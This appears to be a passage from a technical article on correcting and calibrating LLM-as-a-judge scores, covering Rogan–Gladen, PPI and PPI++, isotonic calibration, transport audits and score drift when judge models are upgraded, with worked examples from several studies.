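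The raw pass rate can be too high or too low, depending on the share of replies that are correct. This judge fails 10 per cent of correct replies and passes 5 per cent of incorrect ones, so the two kinds of mistake cancel out when one reply in three is correct. The pass rate overstates the agent's quality when the share is smaller and understates it when the share is larger. For the judge in Lee and colleagues' illustration, which passes 30 per cent of incorrect answers, the mistakes cancel out when 75 per cent of answers are correct.

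The denominator, usually called J, measures how well the judge separates correct replies from incorrect ones. It is 0.85 here and would be 0 for a judge that guessed. The correction divides every error in the numerator by J, so it works badly with weak judges. Landesberg and Narayan report a J of only 0.05 on a test of code correctness, where a 1-point error in the pass rate would move the estimate by 20 points.

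The team also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled replies. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in their interval, which they build from the approximate variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the pass rate on n judged replies, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled replies that staff marked incorrect and correct. With 10,000 judged replies and 200 labelled ones, 130 of them correct, the 95 per cent interval is about 65 ± 4.6 points. Judging a million replies would narrow it only to ± 4.5, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

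Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate how best to divide the labels between correct and incorrect answers. If their illustrative judge passed half of all answers, the rule would assign about 63 per cent of the labels to incorrect answers. But staff don't know which answers are incorrect until they have labelled them, so the rule mostly helps a team that already has a stock of old labels.

### Adding back the average error

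Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, skips the error rates. It takes the mean score on all outputs and adds the mean residual on the labelled ones, where the residual is the oracle label minus the score:

estimate = mean(S on all outputs) + mean(Y − S on labelled outputs)

Suppose staff find 130 of 200 labelled replies correct and the judge passes 121 of the same 200. The mean residual is 9/200, or 4.5 points. If the judge passes 60.25 per cent of all the replies, the PPI estimate is 64.75 per cent. The same formula works for graded scores and needs no assumption about why the judge makes mistakes. The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, so that the average error is the same in both.

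PPI treats the difference between a pass and a fail as worth a full point, which is too much. With this judge, 97 per cent of passed replies are correct, but so are 16 per cent of failed ones, so a pass is really worth about 0.81. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, which the team chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = mean(Y on labelled) + λ × [mean(S on unlabelled) − mean(S on labelled)]

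With λ at 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ at 0 it ignores the judge and averages the labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods. They prove that, for pass-or-fail outcomes and a random sample of labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve in large samples. Ordinary PPI comes next, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise unless the judge is perfect. Applying their formulas to the support team's judge, again with 10,000 judged replies and 200 labels, gives these 95 per cent margins:

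| Method | Agent 65% correct | Agent 92% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, no judge | ± 6.6 points | ± 3.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 4.6 | ± 4.9 |
| PPI | ± 4.0 | ± 4.2 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ± 3.8 | ± 3.0 |

For the better agent, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both do worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85 per cent for Rogan–Gladen to beat the same number of human labels, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. This is a weakness of the estimator more than of the judges, since PPI++ can ignore the judge by setting λ = 0 and so should never do worse than the labels alone in large samples.

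Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per comparison. They treated a random 10 per cent of the votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, raw judge scores gave 90 per cent intervals that in some comparisons never contained the true win rate. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but were almost uninformative, with widths of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. PPI++ and two equivalent methods had roughly the right coverage, with widths of 0.27 to 0.30.

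That is much better than Rogan–Gladen, but 41 to 49 votes on their own would give a simple binomial interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46, and with so few labels even estimating the correction reduces precision somewhat. The lay summary for the conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* calls the calibration-based approach more reliable "often, though not always".

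### How many labels a judge can save

In the table, the same judge reduces the number of labels needed much more for the weaker agent. With unlimited judged replies, PPI++ needs 31 per cent as many labels as would be needed without a judge when the agent is right 65 per cent of the time, but 62 per cent as many when it is right 92 per cent of the time.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

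A pass-or-fail case shows why. Let b be the share of tickets the agent gets right, with b above one half. A guess that every reply is correct would be wrong on a share 1 − b of tickets. A judge that is better than chance but right no more often than the agent cannot improve on this guess, so the best guess after seeing its verdicts is still wrong on 1 − b of tickets. If the best guess about a yes-or-no label has a chance e of being wrong, the label's variance is e(1 − e), which is at least e/2 because e is at most one half. Averaged over the judge's pass and fail verdicts, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2, compared with b(1 − b) before the verdict. The ratio of remaining to original variance is at least 1/(2b), which is never less than one half, and the number of labels needed shrinks in proportion to this ratio.

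The support judge is right on 92 per cent of the weaker agent's replies, well above the agent's own 65 per cent, so the limit doesn't apply. On the better agent's replies, the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the agent, so the limit does apply. This change happened because the agent improved, not because the judge got worse.

Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than this limit allows. The limit matters most for the strongest new models, because no clearly better model exists to judge them. A company checking a cheap support agent with a much stronger judge, or with one that has access to the correct policy, may save considerably more.

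### Calibrating graded scores

A pass-or-fail verdict discards information if the judge can give a score. Calibration keeps that information by fitting a function f from scores to expected outcomes. In Causal Judge Evaluation (CJE), Landesberg and Narayan fit f by isotonic regression, which fits the labels as closely as possible without letting the expected outcome fall as the score rises.

Suppose staff label 100 replies that the judge has scored from 1 to 5:

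| Judge score | Labelled replies | Share correct | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 40% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 35% | 36.7% |
| 4 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 30 | 90% | 90% |

The dip from 40 to 35 per cent breaks the restriction, so the procedure assigns both groups their combined average, 11 correct out of 30, or 36.7 per cent. The team can then apply f to replies without labels. If a new batch has 5, 10, 15, 35 and 35 per cent of its replies at the five scores, the estimate is 0.05 × 20 + 0.25 × 36.7 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.35 × 90, or about 66 per cent correct.

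A judge may still give long answers higher scores than they deserve. CJE's recommended version first fits a flexible curve that predicts the outcome from the score and the answer's length. It then ranks the answers by that prediction and applies isotonic regression to the ranks. The result is a surrogate index f(S, X), as described earlier, with length as X.

Because f is estimated from few labels, it is uncertain, and intervals that ignore this uncertainty are far too narrow. In CJE's experiments, 95 per cent intervals that treated f as exact contained the true value only 15 to 52 per cent of the time. With 1,000 prompts, 5 per cent of them labelled, uncertainty about f made up around 90 per cent of the total variance.

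CJE's remedy first adds the mean residual on the labelled outputs to the estimate, as PPI does. Isotonic regression makes this mean zero on the labels used to fit f, so the method calculates each residual with a version of f fitted to other labels. It then resamples the prompts 2,000 times, refits f each time and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Coverage rose to between 93 and 99 per cent.

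The method also helps a team decide how to split its budget between labels and scores. For a PPI-type estimate, the best ratio of labels to scores is

(spread of residuals / spread of calibrated scores) × √(cost of a score / cost of a label)

The first factor is about 0.68 for the support judge and the agent that is right 65 per cent of the time. If a label costs 16 times as much as a score, as in CJE's benchmark, the team should label about 17 replies for every 100 it scores. If a label costs 75 times as much as a score, the team should label about 8.

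### The CJE benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested CJE on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and five systems answered every prompt. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt. The others were the same model and prompt with a different random seed, the same model with a modified prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 the oracle. Landesberg and Narayan varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the share with oracle labels from 5 to 100 per cent, and ran each combination with 50 random seeds.

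| Method | Pairs of systems in the right order | Best system identified |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Isotonic calibration on the score | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| Calibration on score and length | 94.4% | 89.5% |

These are averages over all the settings. With the full set of prompts and 5 per cent labelled, the last method ordered 99 per cent of pairs correctly. Raw scores already ranked well because their main fault was a mismatch between the judge's scale and the oracle's. Like severity, that mismatch mostly affects levels. Calibrating on the score alone barely changed the ranking, as expected from a function that mostly preserves order, while adding length improved it more.

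The ranking figures are based on the ten pairs that five systems make, and four of those pairs include the deliberately bad system. Another compares the base system with itself under a different seed, so there is hardly any real difference to find. A method that ranked the other nine pairs correctly and guessed at random on this one would score 95 per cent on average. The 99 per cent result comes from scoring essentially all the responses whose oracle labels define the true ranking, so it is weak evidence of how well the ranking would hold on new prompts.

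CJE cuts the cost 14-fold, from $55 for labelling everything to $4.05. This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' limit, which compares label counts at equal precision for a single system. CJE's figure compares costs at similar ranking accuracy, and its intervals are wider than full labelling would give. The $4.05 covers labels for about 250 responses from the base system and depends on one calibration working for all five systems. It excludes the cost of checking that the calibration does work for all of them. At the same price per label, checking the other four systems with 200 labels each would raise the total to about $5.80.

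Landesberg and Narayan also tested a way to evaluate a new system without generating new responses. It reweights the old system's logged responses by how much more likely the new system would be to write each one. This method ranked only 37 to 47 per cent of pairs correctly, about as well as guessing or worse. The old system rarely wrote the kind of response typical of the new one, and reweighting cannot supply examples that aren't in the log. Landesberg and Narayan recommend running the new system and scoring its responses.

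### What goes wrong on a new system

A calibration saves the most when the team can fit it once and reuse it. Each correction requires something different to stay the same.

Suppose the team calibrates on an agent that is right 65 per cent of the time, then evaluates a better one that is right 92 per cent of the time. The judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.90 and 0.95, so the new pass rate is 83.2 per cent. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives the right answer, 92 per cent. PPI with the old mean residual gives 88 per cent. A calibration that maps a pass to 97 per cent and a fail to 16 per cent gives 84 per cent. This last estimate is too low because the better agent writes few bad replies, so 55 per cent of the replies the judge fails are correct, rather than 16 per cent.

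This robustness is Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan–Gladen. Landesberg and Narayan compared Rogan–Gladen with their own method, CJE, on 9,999 Arena comparisons. When 30 or 70 per cent of the calibration labels were positive, compared with 51 per cent of the test labels, CJE's estimate was off by 14 points, towards the share in the calibration data. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points. When the shares matched, CJE was much more precise, with a margin of 1.5 points compared with 13.6 for Rogan–Gladen.

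But Rogan–Gladen only has this advantage if the judge's error rates stay the same, and a new system's style can change them. In the earlier example, a 3-point drop in sensitivity left the new prompt with a pass rate of 58.3 per cent, although 65 per cent of its replies were correct. With a calibration from the old prompt, Rogan–Gladen estimates that 62.7 per cent were correct, and PPI and a calibrated score both give about 62.8. The old prompt's true figure was 63, so all three corrections still show a small loss when the new prompt was 2 points better.

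*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that Rogan–Gladen can severely amplify the error from sharing one calibration between models when J is small. An error of δ in the sensitivity moves the estimate by about θδ/J. That is 2.3 points here, but would be 4.8 if J were 0.41, the average in Landesberg and Narayan's Arena comparison.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, then combining the corrected results. This would help if length explains the judge's mistakes. If the new system's replies differ in style in a way nobody has measured, the team needs labels for that system's replies.

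### The transport test

Landesberg and Narayan turn this into a routine check. For each new system, the team draws a random sample of its outputs, collects oracle labels and calculates the average residual. The calibration is right on average for that system exactly when

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

If the sample average is too far from zero to be explained by chance, the team either recalibrates with labels from the new system or refuses to report its quality level. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per system.

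In the benchmark, the calibration from the base system passed for the different seed, the modified prompt and the larger model. It failed for the deliberately bad system, whose quality the calibrated scores overstated by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan give this system a "corrected" value of about 0.48, against about 0.75 for the others, and say the ranking remained valid. But if 0.48 were the corrected value, the uncorrected value would be 0.79, which would rank the bad system above the others. So 0.48 is probably the uncorrected value.

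A 31-point error in a system built to be bad is easy to detect. A separate test on programming problems produced a more realistic failure. GPT-4o mini judged its own code, unit tests supplied the true outcome, and the calibrated scores overrated the code by an average of 6.5 points (a mean residual of −0.065). The 95 per cent coverage reported for the main benchmark excludes the bad system, so it describes the intervals only where the calibration transfers.

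How small an error can an audit detect? If the residuals have a standard deviation σ, then to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of size δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 7.85 × σ² / δ²

For the support judge and staff verdicts, σ is about 0.27, and the middle column below gives the required numbers. The last column uses seven-day resolution as Y. It assumes, as before, that 80 per cent of tickets are resolved after a pass and 50 per cent after a fail, which makes σ about 0.44.

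| Shift to detect | Labels needed, staff verdict | Labels needed, seven-day resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 31 points | under 10 | about 16 |
| 10 points | 56 | 154 |
| 5 points | 224 | 615 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 3,850 |
| 1 point | 5,600 | 15,400 |

An audit of 50 labels can therefore reliably detect a shift of about 11 points, and an audit of 200 labels can detect a shift of about 5. Landesberg and Narayan tested four systems and used a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, which raises these detectable shifts to about 13 and 6 points. If the self-judging error of 6.5 points occurred in the support agent, an audit of 50 labels would detect it only about 40 per cent of the time.

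The judge's lower sensitivity to the new prompt causes an even smaller error, about 2.2 points. An audit of 200 labels would miss it four times out of five, and the team would still believe the new prompt was slightly worse. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take roughly 1,400 labels.

Passing a small audit is therefore weak evidence that the calibration holds. A safer rule would require the confidence interval for the mean residual to lie within a margin chosen in advance. To show that the shift is under 2 points, the team would need around 1,500 labels even if the true shift were zero.

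A simpler alternative is to add the audit's mean residual to the estimate every time, as PPI does, instead of first testing whether it differs from zero. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but prefer to recalibrate or withhold the estimate when the test fails, because the correction fixes only the average. For a single average, always adding the residual seems better than ignoring it whenever a small sample fails to reach significance. The interval gets wider, as it should when the team knows so little about the new system. With 200 labels, the margin would be about 4 points, which is enough to separate systems that differ by 15 points but not to choose between two similar prompts. Reusing old labels can't narrow that margin without assuming that the old calibration holds for the new system, which is what the audit is meant to test.

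### Errors that leave the average at zero

Collecting more labels doesn't help with errors that cancel, as in the earlier case of refund and password replies. Suppose the calibration scores refund replies 10 points too high and password replies 10 points too low, and each type makes up half the tickets. If refunds later rise to 70 per cent of tickets, the same calibration overstates the agent's quality by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, although neither the agent nor the judge has changed.

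Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and suggest checking the residuals separately within ten bands of the score. That is sensible, but with 200 labels each band gets only 20, enough to detect a shift of about 17 points, or 22 with a stricter threshold to allow for ten tests. A team worried about a particular type of ticket, such as refunds, would do better to sample more of those tickets and test them alone, then reweight the results to match the real mix of tickets when estimating the overall average.

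An error that the judge and the oracle share also leaves the residual at zero. In the CJE benchmark, both were OpenAI models. If both overrated confident wrong answers by 5 points, no calibration or audit would detect the inflation. Landesberg and Narayan say their method does not cover the choice of oracle. The programming test is somewhat reassuring, although unit tests are unusually clear-cut outcomes. They don't depend on a language model's preferences, and calibration in that test reduced the typical error by 32 to 84 per cent for systems that passed the audit, once at least 10 per cent of outputs had labels.

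Customer outcomes avoid this circularity, but they are much noisier. At the resolution rates assumed above, the judge's verdict explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in resolution. PPI++ would therefore need about 900 observed tickets to match the precision of 1,000 without the judge. Even a judge that is excellent at checking policy could reduce the number of tickets needed only slightly, because much of what decides whether a customer writes again has little to do with the reply.

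These outcomes also exist only for customers who received the new prompt's replies. To check a calibration against resolution with a sensitivity of 5 points, the team would have to serve the new prompt to about 600 customers, wait a week, and repeat this whenever it had reason to think the relation had changed. Each check would amount to half of a small A/B test.

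## How scores move when the judge is replaced or updated

Suppose the support agent's pass rate falls from 70 per cent in June to 62 per cent in July, although nobody edited the agent's prompt. The judge may have changed, for example because its provider replaced the underlying model. The outputs may have changed because the agent's provider updated its model or customers began to ask harder questions. Or the standard for a good reply may have changed. If the company tightened its refund policy, some replies that used to be correct are now wrong, and if customers grew less patient, replies that used to settle a problem may no longer do so.

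A change in the standard is easy to overlook because the score may not move. If a refund policy changes but the judge still applies the old one, the pass rate will stay the same even though it is now too high. Human raters can change their standards too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looks for this in about 1.26 million human votes between fixed model versions, where a shift in the votes cannot come from a model update.

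Changes in the judge are the easiest to isolate. Researchers store a set of outputs, score them with the old and new judges under the same rubric, and compare the scores. Any difference beyond normal variation between runs is judge drift, a change in the scores of the same outputs caused by the judge, its prompt or the way the provider serves it.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe each version of a judge as a function from an output x to a score:

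s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

A judge's score for an output x can be written as g(w·z(x) + b), where z(x) is the judge's assessment of the output on separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and w contains the weight it gives each criterion. The constant b raises or lowers every total, and g converts the total to the reported scale without changing the order. A new version of the judge can shift all the scores (b), change the order of the outputs (w), or give different totals nearly the same score because g has become nearly flat.

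Suppose the old judge scores a support reply as 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × tone, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The table compares it with three replacements. One scores everything a point lower, one weights accuracy at 0.4 and tone at 0.6, and one compresses its scores into a range so narrow that they all round to 7.

| Reply | Accuracy, tone | Old judge | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
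|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and civil | 8, 5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7 |
| Correct but curt | 9, 1 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Warm but partly wrong | 6, 8 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 7 |
| Poor | 3, 4 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 7 |

If the pass mark is 6, the old judge passes three replies and the judge with the moved origin passes only one. The team can fix this by lowering the pass mark to 5. More generally, if both versions rank replies in the same order, the team can use a sample scored by both to fit an increasing function that converts old scores to new ones.

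No such conversion works once the new judge ranks outputs in a different order. The old judge gave both the curt reply and the warm one 6.6, so any formula based on the old score gives them the same new score. The new judge gives them 4.2 and 7.2. Zhang and Yang prove that if the relative weights differ and the outputs are varied enough, some pairs always swap places. The team has to re-score everything it wants to compare, or keep the old judge. Re-scoring makes the scores comparable, but only human labels or outcomes can show which judge ranks the outputs better.

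When a judge's scores no longer distinguish better replies from worse ones, converting the scores cannot restore the distinction, and the team should not use the judge for that task. The average would hide the problem here, because the mean score rises from 5.9 to 7, which looks like leniency, even though the scores no longer separate the poor reply from the others.

### Three upgrades on frozen research proposals

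Zhang and Yang tested this scheme on three pairs of open-weight models. Anyone can download and store these models' weights, so they could fix the exact version of each judge. The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which there were human reviewers' ratings and a list of verified defects. Twelve of the proposals were known to be sound and 12 were known to be flawed. In the table, separation is the gap between these two groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

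| Upgrade | Mean shift on the main pool | Separation of sound from flawed | Tau, old version with new | Tau, two runs of one version (old; new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70; 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, not significant | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70; 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34; 0.76 |

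The Qwen upgrade mostly shifted all scores by a similar amount. The tau between the two versions was 0.61, only a little below the 0.68 to 0.70 that each version reached with itself on a second run. A linear conversion fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. Even the best linear conversion explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in the shift from proposal to proposal. Most of that variation was probably noise, though, because it barely repeated when Zhang and Yang scored the proposals again.

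Gemma's average shift is misleading because it combines opposite shifts that nearly cancelled. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign that no single conversion could work, but on its own it isn't conclusive, because a judge that kept the same order and spread its scores more widely would produce the same reversal. The fall in tau is better evidence that the order changed.

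Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, though it still seemed able to assess them. Its written justifications were specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones, which its predecessor had failed to do. The failure was in turning its assessments into scores. A pipeline that checks only whether the judge returns a valid score would not have detected this failure, since all 252 responses that Zhang and Yang audited contained one.

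The paper reports that the Mistral upgrade changed 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for Qwen and 39 per cent for Gemma. A random selection would change 70 per cent. These figures include a lot of noise, since rerunning Mistral Small 3.1 changed 38 per cent of its own selection and rerunning a Qwen judge changed 24 to 29 per cent. An appendix instead gives a range of 34 to 52 per cent for the same three upgrades, and its noise figures imply only about 34 per cent for Mistral. When most scores are tied, the tie-breaking rule largely determines the selection, so the 93 per cent figure is safer evidence of a collapse.

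The collapse didn't occur on every task. When the same two Mistral versions reviewed short programs, the new one was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient, but it separated correct programs from faulty ones almost as well as the old one did. So a team can't rely on a new judge's test results from another domain, even if the weights are the same.

A newer model might also score differently because it has more subject knowledge. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same list of facts from each proposal. The Qwen and Gemma score shifts shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as large an effect. However, the relevant lists covered only about 5 per cent of the defects that reviewers had verified, so the test is weak evidence about what would happen if both judges were given the important flaws.

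Zhang and Yang's results for Qwen alone show that newer judges are not always harsher, contrary to the common belief they set out to test. Scores moved in opposite directions for two other pairs of hosted models. On the larger pool, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and 33 per cent of proposals crossed a pass mark of 6. A conversion fitted to 48 proposals reduced that to 19 per cent. On those 48 proposals, DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one.

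### Severity shifts and "silent drift"

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays, each at least three times. Its comparison of judge versions uses 977 of these, which are practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored out of 1,000 points. All five upgrades changed how harshly the judge scored by more than chance could plausibly explain.

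Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which an upgrade changes severity while agreement with human scores stays practically the same. Sunkavalli measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa (QWK), a version of kappa for graded scores that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Agreement counted as unchanged only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in QWK lay entirely between −0.02 and +0.02. If the prediction had been right, a team that tracked only QWK would have missed the change in severity.

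| Upgrade | Change in average score | 90% interval for change in QWK | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

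None of the five intervals met the condition, so Sunkavalli counts the prediction as refuted and calls version updates "loud instrument changes". The refutation is clear for both Sonnet upgrades and for Nova, but the Opus interval missed the condition by only 0.001, and the Llama interval is compatible with no change in QWK.

The result also depends on the statistic. QWK falls when a judge becomes too severe, because its scores land in different categories from the human ones. The correlations don't measure severity, and they changed by no more than about 0.03. A team that monitored only correlation would have missed the drift and seen Sonnet 4.6 as a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5, even though the average essay score fell by 133 points.

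A school that switched judges between two years would see scores fall by that much even if the students wrote equally well. That fall is about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. The human scores came from online practice platforms, with no information about who gave them or how carefully, so it is hard to tell which judge's scores are closer to the truth. This doesn't affect the shift, which is measured between two judges on the same essays.

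Sunkavalli's English essays are another case where a measured shift did not transfer. Averaged over four sets, Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more lenient than Sonnet 4.5, by about 3 per cent of the score range, whereas on the Portuguese essays it was stricter by 13 per cent. The language, rubric and students all differed, so the cause is unclear. A correction based on the Portuguese essays would have moved the English scores in the wrong direction.

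### The same papers under newer reviewers

Severity matters most when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a major machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. Each model used the official form, which asks for a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The accept share is the percentage of reviews with a 3 or 4.

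On a first sample of 24 papers, the accept share was 82 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It was 46 per cent for Opus 4.7, 54 for Opus 4.8, 17 for Opus 5 and 12 for Opus 5.5, released in September. Human reviewers of the same papers had an accept share of 31 per cent. A venue that flagged every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with the oldest version and 21 of 24 with the newest.

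Guo then registered a test on randomly drawn submissions. On 183 papers, the accept share fell from 62 per cent under Opus 4.6 to 10 per cent under Opus 5.5. On 60 papers, it fell from 68 per cent under Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15 per cent under Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved up in either comparison. A second run of any of the four models on the first sample moved at most 5 of 24 papers across the threshold, so noise can't explain the falls.

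The Opus figure spans four upgrades, so a team that adopts every release would usually see a smaller change each time. Guo compared eleven pairs of consecutive generations across all three companies' product lines. The accept share fell by 25 to 71 points in six pairs and changed by 12 points or less in the other five. OpenAI's models all had low accept shares, between 0 and 29 per cent.

Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73, although the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Much of the change was therefore a shift of the whole scale. But two runs of the same Opus version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, so the ranking of papers probably changed somewhat too. The top 30 per cent by each version's percentiles contained 17 papers, and about 12 were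 on both lists.

To find out where the harshness came from, Guo separated the written critique from the rating. Guo removed scores and recommendations from the reviews that both Opus versions had written for 79 papers, then asked each version to rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. The accept shares were:

| Critique written by | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
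| Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the older critique with the newer one lowers the accept share by 28 points under one scorer and 42 under the other, or 35 on average. Replacing the older scorer with the newer one raises the share by 14 points on average. So Opus 5.5 wrote more damaging critiques but, as a scorer, was more lenient towards the same critiques.

The rest of the fall comes from the difference between a full review and a rating of the critique alone. Opus 4.6 accepted 65 per cent of the papers in its full reviews but only 28 per cent when rating its own critiques alone, a difference of 37 points. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 14 and 7 per cent, a difference of 7 points. The difference shrank by 30 points, which brings the total change on these papers to −35 + 14 − 30 = −51 points.

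The critique effect was again 35 points when a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the rating. It was 24 points after another model rewrote all the critiques in neutral language, so harsher wording explains only part of it. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the paper for 83 per cent of Opus 5.5's points and 87 per cent of Opus 4.6's. If that check is reliable, Opus 5.5 was not simply inventing more faults.

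The results of this decomposition vary with the setup and the models compared. When the scorer could also see the paper, Opus 5.5 became the harsher scorer, by 14 points, rather than the more lenient one. The critiques accounted for 51 points of the fall for Gemini but only 4 for a pair of GPT models. Still, Zhang and Yang found something similar with a different method. They had a language model compare the old and new justifications for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. The substance of the assessment was the same in 46 per cent of these cases for Qwen, but in only 19 per cent for Gemma and 16 per cent for Mistral. Their formula assumes that both versions make the same assessment z(x) and differ only in how they turn it into a score, but a new judge may also assess the content differently.

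### Whether the newer judge is worse

A new judge can shift scores a lot and still be more accurate than the old one. Gemma 4 reordered the proposals more than noise can explain, but its scores also tracked human reviewers' ratings of soundness best among Zhang and Yang's six judges. Its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Both Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than their predecessors did, so restoring the old scores would bring back the old judges' mistakes.

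On Guo's first 24 papers, percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated almost equally well with the average human rating (0.44 and 0.43), and Gemini's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.49. That sample is too small to exclude a moderate difference in either direction. On 99 further papers, Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, while a third human reviewer correlated at 0.23 with that average. The interval for the difference just includes zero. The newest Opus may therefore rank papers at least as well as an individual reviewer, even though its acceptance threshold is far from the reviewers'.

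When Sunkavalli upgraded the judges, the typical error against the human scores fell from 216 to 165 points with the newer Nova model but rose from 170 to 243 with Sonnet 4.6.

Yang and colleagues tested whether upgrades make judges more accurate by comparing four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Three of their datasets contain pairs of answers with a human choice between them, and a fourth contains single answers with graded labels. After they corrected for the number of tests on the pairwise data, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was a significant improvement, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 per cent. No MiniMax release was significantly better or worse than the one before.

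This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. If two judges got different results on 15 per cent of the LLMBar pairs, their accuracy would have to differ by almost 4 points for the difference to be significant. The largest difference between consecutive MiniMax releases on the pairwise data was 2.2 points. Verdicts can also change while accuracy stays the same. A new judge might correct 30 of the old one's mistakes and make 30 new ones, which could change which system wins.

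Pairwise comparison also protects a team from shifts that raise or lower all of a judge's scores by the same amount, because the judge's severity cancels out within each pair. These shifts were the main problem for Qwen and probably for Opus. Pairwise comparison does not protect against changes in how the judge ranks responses.

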